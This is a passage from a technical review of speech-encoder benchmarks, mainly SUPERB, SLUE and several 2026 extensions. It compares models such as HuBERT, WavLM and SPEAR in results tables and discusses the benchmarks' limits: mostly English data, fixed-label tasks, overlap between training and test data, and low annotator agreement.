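| Removing noise (PESQ) ↑ | 2.55 | 2.64 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.75 |

In 2021 Yang and colleagues compared 14 encoders with filterbanks. HuBERT Large cut the word error rate from 23.18% to 3.62% and raised intent accuracy from 9.10% to 98.76%. These gaps have different causes. The speech recognition head is a recurrent network that can learn much of the task itself, and filterbanks were competitive with some of the weaker encoders. The intent classification head is linear, and filterbanks fail almost completely with such a head. Their 8.63% accuracy in keyword spotting is close to chance for 12 classes.

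Speaker identification and speaker verification show this most clearly, because both use VoxCeleb1. In identification, a linear head on filterbank features picks the right speaker for about one in a thousand recordings. In verification, the x-vector network reaches an equal error rate of 9.56% on the same features, so they do contain information about the voice, but in a form that a linear head cannot use. The large gaps on the linear tasks therefore reflect how easily a linear head can use the information in a good encoder's output, more than how much information the output holds.

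PASE+, vq-wav2vec, Mockingjay, modified CPC and TERA did worse than filterbanks on speaker verification. TERA had an equal error rate of 15.89% on that task but 57.57% accuracy in speaker identification, so an encoder can identify known speakers fairly well and still verify new ones poorly. HuBERT Base, less than a third the size of HuBERT Large, beat it at speaker verification (5.11% against 5.98%) and query by example.

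The trained encoders had a smaller lead over filterbanks on the five tasks added in 2022, except on translation, where HuBERT Large had a BLEU score of 20.01 and filterbanks 2.32. On separating voices, five of the 14 encoders scored below filterbanks. HuBERT Large came first with 10.45 decibels, but modified CPC reached 10.40 with 1.84 million parameters, compared with HuBERT Large's 317 million. On removing noise, the best and worst inputs, including filterbanks, were only 0.17 PESQ points apart.

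### Thirty-three models in 2024

Yang and colleagues expanded the 2024 comparison to 33 encoders, including 14 submitted by other researchers. About half of the encoders beat filterbanks on all 15 tasks. Most of the others fell short on one to three tasks, usually removing noise or separating voices. Even DPHuBERT, a compressed model with a quarter of HuBERT Base's parameters, beat filterbanks on every task.

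WavLM Large was the strongest model overall. Yang and colleagues compared it with the best published systems that did not use self-supervised learning, and it came close to or beat them on eight tasks: speech recognition, keyword spotting, speaker identification, speaker verification, emotion recognition, intent classification, slot filling and translation. This is a strong result for a frozen encoder with small heads, but the comparison is not a controlled test of self-supervised learning, because WavLM had learned from 94,000 hours of unlabelled speech, some of it from the same kind of audiobooks as LibriSpeech. Diarization and phoneme recognition had no earlier results to compare with.

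WavLM Large's clearest advantage was in diarization, where its error rate was 3.24%, while HuBERT Large, wav2vec 2.0 Large and Data2vec Large were all between 5.5% and 5.8%. This fits WavLM's training on overlapping voices. Data2vec Large was better than WavLM at recognizing phonemes (2.55% errors) but much worse at identifying speakers, with 76.77% accuracy against WavLM's 95.49%.

### The gap in separation and noise removal

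No encoder performed nearly as well as the best specialized systems for separating voices (TDANet) or removing noise (CMGAN). One likely cause is the stride, the time between one vector and the next. WavLM Large produces a vector every 20 milliseconds, while competitive systems for these tasks usually have strides below 10 milliseconds. A mask that changes only every 20 milliseconds cannot follow fast changes in the sound. Yang and colleagues cite a study that found consistent improvements from smaller strides.

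The benchmark's recipe also lowers the scores. Tsai and colleagues predicted masks over frequencies instead of working on the waveform directly, partly because of the encoders' stride and partly to save computing power. The gap therefore reflects both the encoders and the heads, and the results do not show how much each contributes. Within this recipe, the encoder has little effect on noise removal, as replacing filterbanks with WavLM Large raises PESQ only from 2.55 to 2.70.

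### Voice conversion and the source speaker

WavLM led on most tasks, but CoBERT Base, which is about the size of HuBERT Base, and the two Data2vec models did best on voice conversion. Yang and colleagues compared them with competing models on three tasks.

| Encoder | Phoneme recognition (error) ↓ | Speaker identification ↑ | Voice conversion (distortion) ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBERT Base | 3.08 | 72.66 | 6.99 |
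| Data2vec Base | 4.69 | 70.21 | 7.07 |
| WavLM Base | 4.84 | 84.51 | 7.43 |
| HuBERT Base | 5.40 | 81.42 | 7.47 |
| Data2vec Large | 2.55 | 79.24 | 7.02 |
| HuBERT Large | 3.54 | 90.33 | 7.22 |
| WavLM Large | 3.09 | 95.25 | 7.30 |

The encoders that convert voices best are the least accurate at identifying speakers. Their vectors keep less of the source speaker's identity, so less of the original voice remains in the converted speech. The vectors also need good phoneme information so that the synthesizer produces the right words.

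The 2022 results for vq-wav2vec, a predecessor of wav2vec 2.0, show that a model can meet one of these requirements without the other. A head could identify the speaker from the model's vectors only 38.80% of the time, and the model's distortion of 7.08 was the lowest that year. But its phone error rate was 33.48%, and a recognizer's word error rate on the converted speech was 13.4%, compared with 8.0% for HuBERT Base.

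El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss (2026), in *OLIVE*, came to the same explanation from their own runs, in which Data2vec and Data2vec 2.0 had the lowest speaker accuracy among the established encoders and some of the best conversion scores. But when they trained an encoder much like Data2vec 2.0 whose early layers could also rebuild the waveform, speaker identification accuracy rose from 45.5% to 64.6% while voice conversion distortion stayed at 7.28. Extra speaker information therefore does not always hurt conversion. It may have done no harm here because it sat in early layers, to which the weighted sum could give little weight.

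### New models in 2025 and 2026

SPEAR Large's developers ran WavLM Large over unlabelled speech, converted the vectors from its 21st layer into sets of 16 discrete codes, and trained a new encoder to predict the codes, including those for hidden stretches of speech. The codes preserve finer detail than the k-means groups that HuBERT and WavLM predict. SPEAR Large is similar in size to WavLM Large and was trained on nearly the same data, but it beat WavLM Large on 12 of the 15 tasks, all except translation, query by example and voice conversion.

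The twelve wins differ greatly in size. Diarization errors fell from 3.24% to 2.30%, speaker verification errors from 3.77% to 3.14%, and phone errors from 3.06% to 2.56%. In speaker identification and intent classification, the lead is only about five test recordings each, and in keyword spotting it is no more than one recording out of 3,081, because scores on these tests are already close to the maximum. The 1.5-point gain in emotion recognition is hard to judge because reported scores for WavLM Large vary. SPEAR's developers list 70.62%, but the 2024 comparison by SUPERB's developers also contains a figure of 68.87%.

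A smaller experiment explains part of the gain with overlapping voices. Like WavLM, SPEAR trains on mixed recordings, but it predicts codes from both recordings, in proportion to their loudness, while WavLM predicts codes from only the main one. Yang and colleagues trained Base-size SPEAR models both ways on LibriSpeech. Using codes from both recordings cut diarization errors from 3.78% to 3.01% and improved separation from 10.76 to 11.17 decibels, but speaker identification accuracy hardly changed (88.4% and 88.3%).

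SPEAR's voice conversion scores cannot be compared with older ones because the recipe in the S3PRL code has changed. Among the SPEAR models trained on speech and other sounds, distortion rose slightly with model size, from 7.34 to 7.44. The developers suspect that the larger models overfit the few minutes of training speech.

The SPEAR paper also reports results for encoders built for general audio. Dasheng, with 1.2 billion parameters and 272,000 hours of training audio, almost equals SPEAR Large at keyword spotting (97.73%), but its word error rate in speech recognition is 13.8%, compared with 3.24% for SPEAR Large. An encoder can therefore score well on the short classification tasks and still lack the detail needed to transcribe a sentence.

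*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (October 2026) found the same split in two language models of a new kind, which take in audio without a separate encoder. It used SUPERB to test whether the models' early layers act as an encoder. The models were competitive on the tasks that average the vectors over a whole recording, but they fell behind the self-supervised encoders on phoneme and speech recognition, which need a good vector at every moment.

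El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss reran SUPERB on 14 tasks, omitting only the recognition of unfamiliar speech. Their encoder, OLIVE, and its main rivals are all Base-size models trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech, so differences should come mainly from the training method. In separating voices, OLIVE's best versions achieved an improvement of 12.3 decibels, compared with 10.8 for WavLM Base. Training on mixtures improved results on speaker and sound-quality tasks but reduced accuracy in phoneme and speech recognition.

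The authors lacked the computing power to search for learning rates and used the default for every model, which makes the scores less reliable. WavLM Base reached only 62.3% in speaker identification, whereas the 2024 comparison reported 84.51% with the best learning rate. OLIVE's highest score, 83.1%, is far ahead of every rival in the same table but below WavLM Base's 84.51%. OLIVE might also improve with a better learning rate, so the comparison does not show which model is stronger on this task.

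Other work aims at small encoders. *S-JEPA* (2026) reports a word error rate of 12.10%, the lowest of 12 methods with fewer than 90 million parameters, ahead of DeCoAR 2.0 (13.02%) and DistilHuBERT (13.37%). HuBERT Base, just above that limit with 95 million parameters, has a much lower word error rate of 6.42%.

### The leaderboard today

When SUPERB opened its public leaderboard in 2021, the organizers planned one track for frozen encoders with identical heads and a later one open to any method, including fine-tuning. Papers still take reference scores from the leaderboard, as *S-JEPA* did for its rivals in June 2026. However, the strongest recent results, such as those for SPEAR and OLIVE, appear in papers by researchers who ran the benchmark themselves, so the current leader is easy to overlook. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) still describes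 WavLM as by far the best open-source model on SUPERB, eight months after SPEAR overtook it on most tasks.

Many researchers now use only some of the tasks, often for a different purpose. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* (2026) uses SUPERB's data splits and metrics for intent, emotion and speaker identification to compare ways of fine-tuning nine versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. *Quieter Than the Room* (2026) uses four tasks to measure how background sounds affect frozen encoders, with heads trained on clean speech. Its scores on clean recordings differ from the published ones by at most 0.3 points for intent and 1.6 for emotion, and by 1.1 to 2.1 points of word error rate. The recognition and verification heads were deliberately trained only briefly, so these differences do not mean that the published results are wrong. But the gap in word error rate is larger than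 the difference between HuBERT Large and SPEAR XLarge, so scores from such partial reruns cannot be placed in the leaderboard's ranking.

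## What English recordings and fixed labels leave untested

Critics of SUPERB mostly complain that many of its tasks only require choosing a label from a fixed list and that almost all of its recordings are in English. The complaint about labels fits the ten tasks of 2021 better than the full set of fifteen, but the one about English fits both, because the 2022 extension added other languages for only one task.

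### What the heads have to produce

The ten original tasks need four kinds of output.

| Output | Tasks |
|---|---|
| One label for the whole recording | Keyword spotting, speaker identification, emotion recognition, intent classification |
| A decision on whether two recordings match | Query by example, speaker verification |
| Labels for every moment | Diarization |
| A written sequence | Phoneme recognition, speech recognition, slot filling |

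Four of the fifteen tasks ask for a single label. They are simple to score, but the head can only choose from a fixed list. A head trained on SUPERB's four emotions has to label a frightened voice neutral, happy, sad or angry. Speech recognition and slot filling are more open because the head outputs letters, so it can spell words that were not in its training data. All five tasks added in 2022 produce text or sound.

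A task with a fixed list of answers can rank encoders much as a far more open task does. Tsai and colleagues ranked filterbanks and 14 encoders on each task and compared the rankings. The ranking for translation, where the head has to write German sentences, agreed most closely with those for speech recognition and for intent classification, which has a fixed list of answers. But the comparison included some very weak encoders, which almost any test can tell apart from strong ones.

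### Tasks that barely separate the best models

Telling strong encoders apart is harder, especially in intent classification and keyword spotting. The next table converts the accuracies that Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 to numbers of wrong answers.

| Encoder | Keyword accuracy | Wrong, out of 3,081 | Intent accuracy | Wrong, out of 3,793 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 96.27 | 115 | 95.68 | 164 |
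| HuBERT Large | 95.29 | 145 | 98.76 | 47 |
| Data2vec Large | 96.75 | 100 | 98.31 | 64 |
| WavLM Large | 97.47 | 78 | 99.31 | 26 |

SPEAR XLarge later got about 58 keywords and 15 intents wrong, so a better encoder can now gain very little on either task. Keyword spotting was a weak test of strong encoders even in 2021, when HuBERT Large scored 95.29%, slightly below the original wav2vec's 95.59%. HuBERT Large has ten times as many parameters, and its phone error rate was 3.53% against wav2vec's 31.58%.

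Shon, Pasad and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *SLUE* that many models were already nearly perfect on SUPERB's intent data, and objected that the slot-filling recordings are synthetic. Slot filling still leaves room for improvement, since WavLM Large has an F1 of 92.21, but the remaining errors are on computer-generated voices. The task does not test how an encoder copes with real callers, who hesitate, restart sentences and phone from noisy rooms. SLUE's own tasks use natural speech from parliamentary debates and interviews.

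### Audiobooks for both training and testing

Four of the fifteen tasks use LibriSpeech audiobooks, either directly or in artificial mixtures. All 33 encoders in the 2024 comparison had trained on LibriSpeech or the larger Libri-Light, and 28 of them had trained only on English audiobooks, according to Yang and colleagues' published list of training data.

The encoders were not trained on the test recordings, which are a separate part of LibriSpeech. But many were pretrained, without transcripts, on the 100 hours that SUPERB uses to train its heads, and the test recordings are of the same kind. An encoder trained on telephone calls or French radio would start at a disadvantage on these four tasks, even if it were just as good on the speech its users care about.

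The other tasks also use mostly English speech. The query-by-example data were originally multilingual, but Yang and colleagues kept only the English part "as the first step". The speaker tasks contain some speech in other languages, because VoxCeleb1 comes from YouTube videos of people from many backgrounds. When Shon and colleagues reused its test set for SLUE, they took only the English portion, which covers 35 of the 40 speakers. The organizers deliberately included speech in other languages only in the task that tests recognition of unfamiliar speech.

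### One task for three other languages

That task has four parts, covering Spanish, Mandarin, Arabic and informal American conversations, and the final score is the unweighted average of the four error rates. The table gives the 2024 results. The Mandarin figure for WavLM Large was calculated from its average and the other three results.

| Test | Errors counted in | wav2vec 2.0 Large | HuBERT Large | WavLM Large | WavLM's lead over HuBERT |
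|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Words | 34.30 | 28.89 | 24.39 | 4.50 |
| Arabic | Words | 52.91 | 48.95 | 46.72 | 2.23 |
| Mandarin | Characters | 23.43 | 22.02 | about 19.9 | about 2.1 |
| Spontaneous English | Words | 61.16 | 69.70 | 39.65 | 30.05 |
| Average | Mixed | 42.90 | 42.28 | 32.66 | 9.62 |

WavLM Large leads HuBERT Large by an average of 9.62 points across four tests, but this average overstates its advantage in languages other than English. Its 30-point lead in conversational English accounts for 7.5 of those points, and the other three languages together account for only about two.

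The average can also cancel out real differences. HuBERT Large beats wav2vec 2.0 Large in all three other languages but loses by 8.5 points on spontaneous English, so their averages are only 0.6 points apart. HuBERT Large would still be the better choice for Spanish, and wav2vec 2.0 Large for transcribing American conversations.

The average also combines character error rate for Mandarin with word error rate for the other parts, and a point of one is not equivalent to a point of the other. Each part counts for a quarter, although the Spanish test has 366 recordings (37 minutes) and the Mandarin test has 9,338 (more than 15 hours).

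Tsai and colleagues also tested the effect of multilingual training. XLSR has the same architecture as wav2vec 2.0 Large and was trained on a similar amount of speech (56,000 hours versus 60,000), but in 53 languages instead of English alone.

| Encoder | Spanish | Mandarin | Arabic | Spontaneous English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (English) | 35.75 | 25.07 | 54.29 | 63.64 |
| XLSR (53 languages) | 26.90 | 22.97 | 49.63 | 63.05 |

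XLSR made fewer errors in Spanish, Mandarin and Arabic and did about equally well on spontaneous English. This is good evidence that English-only training lowers accuracy in other languages, but XLSR's pretraining data included the recordings that Tsai and colleagues used to train the heads for those three languages. This gave it the same kind of advantage that the English models have on LibriSpeech. WavLM Large, which trained on English, later reached an error rate of 24.39% in Spanish, lower than XLSR's. The quality and variety of the training speech can therefore matter as much as its language.

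Results on three languages do not show how well encoders handle other languages, and the task measures only transcription. ML-SUPERB covers many more, with 143 languages at first and later more than 200 language varieties.

### Less training data, noise and reverberation

Yang and colleagues concede that the evaluation is "slightly biased towards the pre-training data distribution" and call it a first step beyond testing speech recognition alone. They also say the encoders are far from universal. Most of them, for example, learned from single-microphone recordings, so they cannot tell where a sound comes from.

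Their main defence is that the ranking holds up when conditions change. They retrained the heads for phoneme recognition, speaker identification and emotion recognition on four Large encoders (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Data2vec and WavLM) in harder conditions. In one set of tests they cut the training data from 100 hours to one hour and then ten minutes for phoneme recognition, and to 30 and then five recordings per speaker or emotion for the other two tasks. In another they added background noise 3, 6 or 9 decibels quieter than the speech, reverberation, or both.

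The order of the encoders stayed the same throughout for speaker identification and emotion recognition. Phoneme recognition had exceptions:

- HuBERT Large and WavLM Large were nearly level with 100 hours of training speech (3.29% and 3.22% errors), but HuBERT Large coped better with one hour or ten minutes.
- Data2vec Large lost the least accuracy as the training data shrank.
- WavLM Large coped better with distorted recordings, and it overtook Data2vec Large when both noise and reverberation were present.

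The exceptions matter because they involve the strongest models on a task where the standard scores are close. WavLM's result also fits its training on mixed recordings.

Tsai and colleagues had earlier tested filterbanks and four encoders on translation, recognition of unfamiliar speech and voice separation, with the training data cut to 10%, 5% and 1%. The ranking hardly changed at 10%. At 5%, modified CPC fell from first to fourth in separation, while the other four systems kept their relative order. At 1%, most systems failed, with translation scores below 0.4 BLEU and error rates above 92% on unfamiliar speech, so the ranking means little.

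These experiments are evidence that the benchmark's rankings don't depend on a particular amount of clean training speech. They do much less to answer the complaint about its scope. In the noise tests, the heads were trained on distorted speech, so the results show whether the encoder's vectors retain useful information, not whether a system built on clean speech keeps working in a noisy room. The researchers added the noise and echo by computer instead of recording people in noisy rooms, and except in the unfamiliar-speech task, all the speech came from SUPERB's usual, mostly English data.

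### Real conversations and several microphones

The Conversational Speech Processing Benchmark (*CSPB*; Huang, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2026) applies SUPERB's method to real conversations, keeping the frozen encoder, the weighted sum of layers and small recurrent heads.

| Dataset | Setting | Hours | Speakers | Overlapping speech | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings | 98 | 3–5 | 13.6% | English |
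| AliMeeting | Meetings | 126 | 2–4 | 27.8% | Mandarin |
| MMCSG | Conversations recorded with smart glasses | 26 | 2 | 11.7% | English |
| DiPCo | Dinner parties | 5 | 4 | 27.9% | English |

The benchmark has three tasks. The first, speech recognition, follows SUPERB's setup. The second, diarization, covers whole meetings instead of short two-speaker mixtures. To isolate the encoder's contribution, Huang and colleagues give the system the correct match between its short stretches of speech and the speakers, which a complete system would have to work out itself. The third task is to separate voices and remove noise and echo together.

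Recordings of real meetings have no clean version of each voice to compare the third task's output with. Huang and colleagues therefore train the head on simulated mixtures, apply it to real recordings, and score the separation by how few errors a fixed speech recognizer makes on the result.

The next table shows speech recognition with a single microphone. The Mandarin column counts characters and the others count words.

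| Encoder | AMI | MMCSG | DiPCo | AliMeeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filterbanks | 89.3 | 86.1 | 97.0 | 60.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 67.1 | 46.4 | 92.0 | 54.4 |
| HuBERT Large | 56.3 | 40.8 | 85.2 | 49.2 |
| WavLM Large | 35.5 | 24.3 | 63.6 | 42.6 |
| Whisper Medium (encoder only) | 45.4 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 37.4 |

HuBERT Large and WavLM Large differ by less than half a point in word error rate on SUPERB's audiobooks, but by 20.8 points on AMI meetings. The DiPCo figures are the least reliable, because the collection has only ten sessions and no training portion. Huang and colleagues started from heads trained on AMI and continued training on DiPCo's development recordings.

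The smaller models help to explain WavLM's lead. WavLM Base and WavLM Base+ have the same design, but Base was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks and Base+ on 94,000 hours of more varied speech. Their word error rates on AMI were 62.8% and 49.3%. HuBERT Base, which was trained on the same audiobooks as WavLM Base but without mixed recordings, had a rate of 65.4%. Most of the improvement over HuBERT Base therefore came with the larger and more varied data, although the comparison cannot separate the effects of quantity and variety.

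SUPERB focuses on self-supervised encoders, but Whisper Medium, which was trained to transcribe and translate speech, had the lowest diarization error on all four datasets, for example 23.6% on DiPCo against 26.8% for WavLM Large. Its encoder also beat WavLM Large on Mandarin recognition but lost to it on the three English datasets, as one would expect from a model trained on many languages.

AMI recorded the same meetings in several ways, so Huang and colleagues could measure the effect of each difficulty. The figures are word error rates.

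| AMI recording | HuBERT Base | WavLM Base+ |
|---|---|---|
| Each speaker's own headset | 32.2 | 22.4 |
| All headsets added together | 47.4 | 34.8 |
| Eight distant microphones, combined | 56.6 | 43.3 |
| One distant microphone | 65.4 | 49.3 |

Mixing the headset signals together makes voices overlap without adding distance, and it worsens scores by 12 to 15 points. Moving to one distant microphone worsens them by another 15 to 18 points. Combining eight distant microphones through beamforming recovers six to nine points. Beamforming aligns the signals so that sound from the speaker's direction adds up and other sound partly cancels.

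For WavLM Large, eight microphones lowered recognition error on AMI from 35.5% to 32.7%, but diarization error rose slightly from 15.7% to 16.0%. UniX-Encoder, which takes input from all the microphones directly, had a lower diarization error on AMI than beamforming with WavLM Base+ (16.1% against 16.9%) but a much higher recognition error (53.4% against 43.3%). Huang and colleagues attribute this to its 700 hours of training speech. That speech included recordings from AMI and AliMeeting, so training and test material overlap here too.

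### Fake speech

SUPERB also leaves out the detection of computer-generated voices. *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Ali, Adupa and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 frozen encoders on this task. Its benchmark, Spoof-SUPERB, treats detection much like SUPERB's one-label tasks, with a small classifier that decides whether speech is real or fake. Ali and colleagues trained all the classifiers on fakes from the ASVspoof 2019 competition and tested them on eight datasets, including newer fakes. The table shows equal error rates, for which guessing gives 50%, on four of these datasets and the mean over all eight.

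| Encoder | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | Famous Figures | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 1.99 | 20.07 | 29.60 | 45.39 | 17.41 |
| UniSpeech-SAT | 1.96 | 16.79 | 46.60 | 49.80 | 19.50 |
| WavLM Large | 2.27 | 24.33 | 35.37 | 49.70 | 20.56 |
| HuBERT Large | 2.79 | 21.04 | 48.44 | 52.99 | 22.71 |
| SSAST | 11.69 | 47.11 | 36.89 | 40.18 | 29.55 |
| Filterbanks | 42.83 | 48.39 | 48.43 | 47.11 | 46.53 |

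On the competition's own test data, the best encoders have similar error rates of about 2%. On Famous Figures, a collection of faked speech by well-known people, XLS-R's error rate is 17 points lower than UniSpeech-SAT's. On deepfakes that circulated in 2024, nearly every encoder does little better than guessing. SSAST has the lowest error rate there, 40.18%. It trained on general sounds as well as speech and did poorly on most of the other datasets.

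Ali and colleagues attribute XLS-R's overall lead to its training on more than 400,000 hours of speech in dozens of languages. Wav2vec 2.0 Large, which has a similar architecture and training method but trained on only 60,000 hours, all in English, had a mean error of 28.65%. The comparison does not show whether the languages or the extra hours made the difference. Ali and colleagues also note that the training data of XLS-R and WavLM may overlap with ASVspoof 5, one of the eight test sets, though both encoders did well elsewhere.

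Adding background chatter and reverberation to the 2019 test raised XLS-R's error from 1.99% to 9.42% and TERA's from 9.11% to 57.57%, which is worse than guessing.

The classifiers failed on 2024 deepfakes, but the encoders may still capture the information needed to detect them. Ali and colleagues trained every classifier on 2019 fakes to keep the comparison fair, not to get the best detector. Training on recent fakes might give much better results with the same frozen encoders.

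## SLUE: understanding natural speech

In 2021 researchers had few free datasets for testing whether a system understands what people say. SUPERB's two tasks of this kind were too easy or used synthetic speech. The older ATIS (spoken questions about air travel) and Switchboard (telephone conversations) had restrictive licences, and systems already scored almost perfectly on ATIS. ASR-GLUE contained recordings of six people reading GLUE's texts aloud, but no training speech. Shon and colleagues therefore built the Spoken Language Understanding Evaluation (SLUE) from freely available recordings of real speakers.

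The method also differs from SUPERB's. For their baselines, the developers fine-tuned the whole encoder instead of freezing it. They also ran pipelines and end-to-end systems on the same recordings to find out which tasks need only a good transcript and which benefit from the audio. They kept the labelled training sets small because they expected pre-trained encoders to need few labels.

Phase 1 covers speech recognition, named entities and sentiment. A year later, *SLUE Phase-2* (Shon, Arora and colleagues, 2022) added four tasks. The table gives the number of recordings, with hours in brackets.

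| Task | Recordings | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, named entities | European Parliament speeches (VoxPopuli) | 5,000 (14.5) | 1,842 (4.9) |
| Speech recognition, sentiment | YouTube interviews (VoxCeleb) | 5,777 (12.8) | 3,553 (7.8) |
| Dialogue acts | Simulated calls to a bank | 11,344 (6.8) | 6,121 (3.6) |
| Question answering | Spoken Wikipedia articles and recorded questions | 46,186 (244) | 2,382 (25.8) |
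| Summaries | TED talks | 3,384 (664) | 424 (84) |
| Time boundaries of names | The same Parliament speeches | none | 1,838 (4.9) |

SLUE's speech is "natural" in that people rather than synthesizers produced it, but most of it was prepared. Pasad, who helped build the benchmark, lists the Parliament speeches and TED talks as oratory, the bank calls as scripted and the question-answering data as read aloud. Only the YouTube interviews are unscripted conversation, so SLUE tests spontaneous speech less than the word "natural" suggests.

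### Named entities in Parliament

Named entity recognition means finding the names, dates, quantities and similar items in a sentence and labeling each with its type. Four annotators marked these entities in transcripts of the Parliament speeches, following the guidelines of OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text. OntoNotes has 18 types, but for scoring, Shon and colleagues dropped five rare ones and merged the rest into seven: places, quantities, organizations, dates and times, nationalities and similar groups, people, and laws.

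The end-to-end systems write special characters into the transcript, much as SUPERB's slot-filling head does. Each of the 18 entity types has its own character to mark the start of an entity, and `]` marks the end of any entity. The dollar sign stands for nationalities and groups, and the percent sign for countries and cities. In one training sentence, the target text begins `the $ irish ] system` and ends `by the % eu ]`. These characters are not spoken, so the model has to learn from the surrounding speech where to write them.

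Training uses CTC, as in ordinary speech recognition. At test time, the software extracts the entities from the decoded text. In this example it finds two pairs, "irish" as a group and "eu" as a place, and compares them with the annotators' pairs. The main F1 score counts a pair as correct only if both the words and the type match. A second score, label-F1, checks only the type.

If the model writes `the $ iris ] system` and gets the rest right, one of its two pairs is correct and it has found one of the two true pairs, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Label-F1 is 1 because both types are right. A large gap between F1 and label-F1 therefore suggests spelling errors, although a wrongly placed start or end has the same effect.

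Every entity counts equally towards the score, so the most common types affect it most. The test set has 731 place entities and only 81 person entities. A good result on SLUE is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would catch customers' names in phone calls.

To estimate human performance, Shon and colleagues had the test set annotated a second time. The second pass had an F1 of only 0.79 when scored against the first. In 88% of the disagreements, the two passes differed on whether a phrase was an entity or on where it began and ended. Some of these differences were systematic, which suggests unclear guidelines more than careless work. The developers planned further passes, but Pasad's 2025 thesis still uses the original labels.

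A text model that reads the correct transcripts scores 81.4, slightly above the second human pass, probably because it learned the conventions of the original annotation from the training sentences. The human score is therefore not an upper limit, and a difference of a point or two between strong systems may only reflect how well each one imitates those conventions.

### Sentiment in interviews

For the sentiment task, annotators listened to interview clips and labelled each one positive, negative or neutral. Laughter, encouragement and joy counted as positive, and a raised voice, sarcasm or a dismissive manner as negative. VoxCeleb contains only the guest's side of each conversation, so the annotators had to imagine the interviewer's questions.

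Each test clip received five labels from a pool of six annotators. Shon and colleagues kept a label if at least three annotators agreed. They excluded from scoring the 104 clips without that agreement, along with 23 that mixed positive and negative feeling. Agreement among the annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which is in the usual range for emotion in natural speech. The training clips have only one label each, so their labels are probably noisier than the test labels.

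About 74% of the scored test clips are neutral, and only 168 are negative. The metric, macro-averaged F1, is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so the negative class counts for a third of the score. A system that always answered "neutral" would be right about 74% of the time but would have a macro F1 of about 28.

An additional round of human labeling scored 0.39 on negative clips, 0.82 on neutral clips and 0.67 on positive clips, an average of about 63 out of 100. The best systems of 2021 scored about 66. On this test, they matched the majority vote at least as well as one more listener did, and higher scores would be hard to interpret.

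### Pipelines and end-to-end systems in 2021

The pipelines combined a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 recognizer with DeBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. The end-to-end systems added a small head to the same kind of speech encoder. To measure how much recognition errors lowered the scores, Shon and colleagues also gave DeBERTa the correct transcripts. The table shows the results with wav2vec 2.0 Large.

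| System | Entities (F1) | Entities (label-F1) | Sentiment (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript and DeBERTa | 81.4 | 85.7 | 66.8 |
| Pipeline | 71.8 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| End-to-end | 64.8 | 73.4 | 50.1 |

In her thesis, Pasad gives a lower figure for the entity pipeline, 69.6, which narrows its lead over the end-to-end system from 7.0 to 4.8 points.

Recognition errors lower the pipeline's score by almost ten points on entities but hardly at all on sentiment. A single wrong letter makes a name wrong, whereas a transcript with several wrong words usually still shows whether the speaker is pleased or annoyed. Adding a language model cut the recognizer's word error rate on the interviews from 13.8% to 11.1%, but the pipeline's sentiment score did not improve, going from 65.7 to 65.5.

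The end-to-end system did much worse than the pipelines on sentiment, even though its input included the speaker's tone. Shon and colleagues attribute the pipelines' overall advantage to the size of their text model. Sentiment in these interviews seems to depend heavily on what people say, and DeBERTa had learned far more about words than a speech encoder fine-tuned on 12.8 hours of clips.

Another result, from the end-to-end entity system in the table, supports this. The system chose among 500 candidate outputs with a 4-gram language model, which estimates how likely each word is after the three before it. That language model was trained on only the 5,000 training sentences.

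| End-to-end entity system | Without language model | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours of unlabelled audio | 49.6 | 63.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, 60,000 hours | 50.5 | 64.8 |

The simple language model added about 14 points, while a larger encoder trained on 60 times more audio added only one. Shon and colleagues suggest that the speech encoders had learned little about meaning, so even a little language knowledge helped a lot. Part of the gain must come from better spelling, though, because the Base model's label-F1 rose by only about eight points.

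### Language and domain mismatch

SLUE's Parliament data allowed a rough comparison of two kinds of mismatch between pretraining data and a task. One wav2vec 2.0 Base model was pretrained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, which match the test data in language but not in setting. Another was pretrained on 100,000 hours of multilingual Parliament speech, which comes from the same setting but is mostly in other languages. The table gives results without a language model.

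| Task | English audiobooks | Multilingual Parliament speech |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, word error rate ↓ | 18.4 | 22.8 |
| Parliament, entities (F1) ↑ | 49.6 | 47.9 |
| Interviews, word error rate ↓ | 20.9 | 33.7 |
| Interviews, sentiment (F1) ↑ | 48.6 | 38.9 |

The audiobook model did better in every row, despite having trained on about a hundredth as much audio. Shon and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in language hurts performance more than a mismatch in domain. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the interviews match neither model's setting. Only the first two rows compare the two kinds of mismatch, and the difference on entities is under two points. The comparison also involves only one pair of models.

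### Four harder tasks

Phase 2 moved from short clips towards conversations and long recordings. Its developers also dropped Phase 1's single SLUE score because they did not expect one model to suit such different tasks.

A **dialogue act** is the function of an utterance in a conversation. "Can you repeat that please?" is a request for repetition, and "uh-huh" is a backchannel, a signal that the listener is following. The recordings for this task come from the Harper Valley Bank corpus, in which 59 speakers acted out calls between customers and bank staff. Its original labels were generated automatically, so professional annotators listened to the calls and assigned new labels from a list of 18. An utterance can have several labels, and the metric is again macro-averaged F1.

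**Question answering.** The system hears a question and a 40-second stretch of a Wikipedia article read aloud, and must mark where in the recording the answer begins and ends. Crowd workers recorded questions from five existing text datasets. For each question, a program then searched about 37,000 stretches of Spoken Wikipedia for one whose transcript contained the answer and ranked high in both a keyword search and a search by meaning.

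The metric, frame-F1, measures overlap in time. If the answer runs from second 12 to second 14 and the system marks seconds 13 to 16, the overlap is one second. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and frame-F1 is 0.4.

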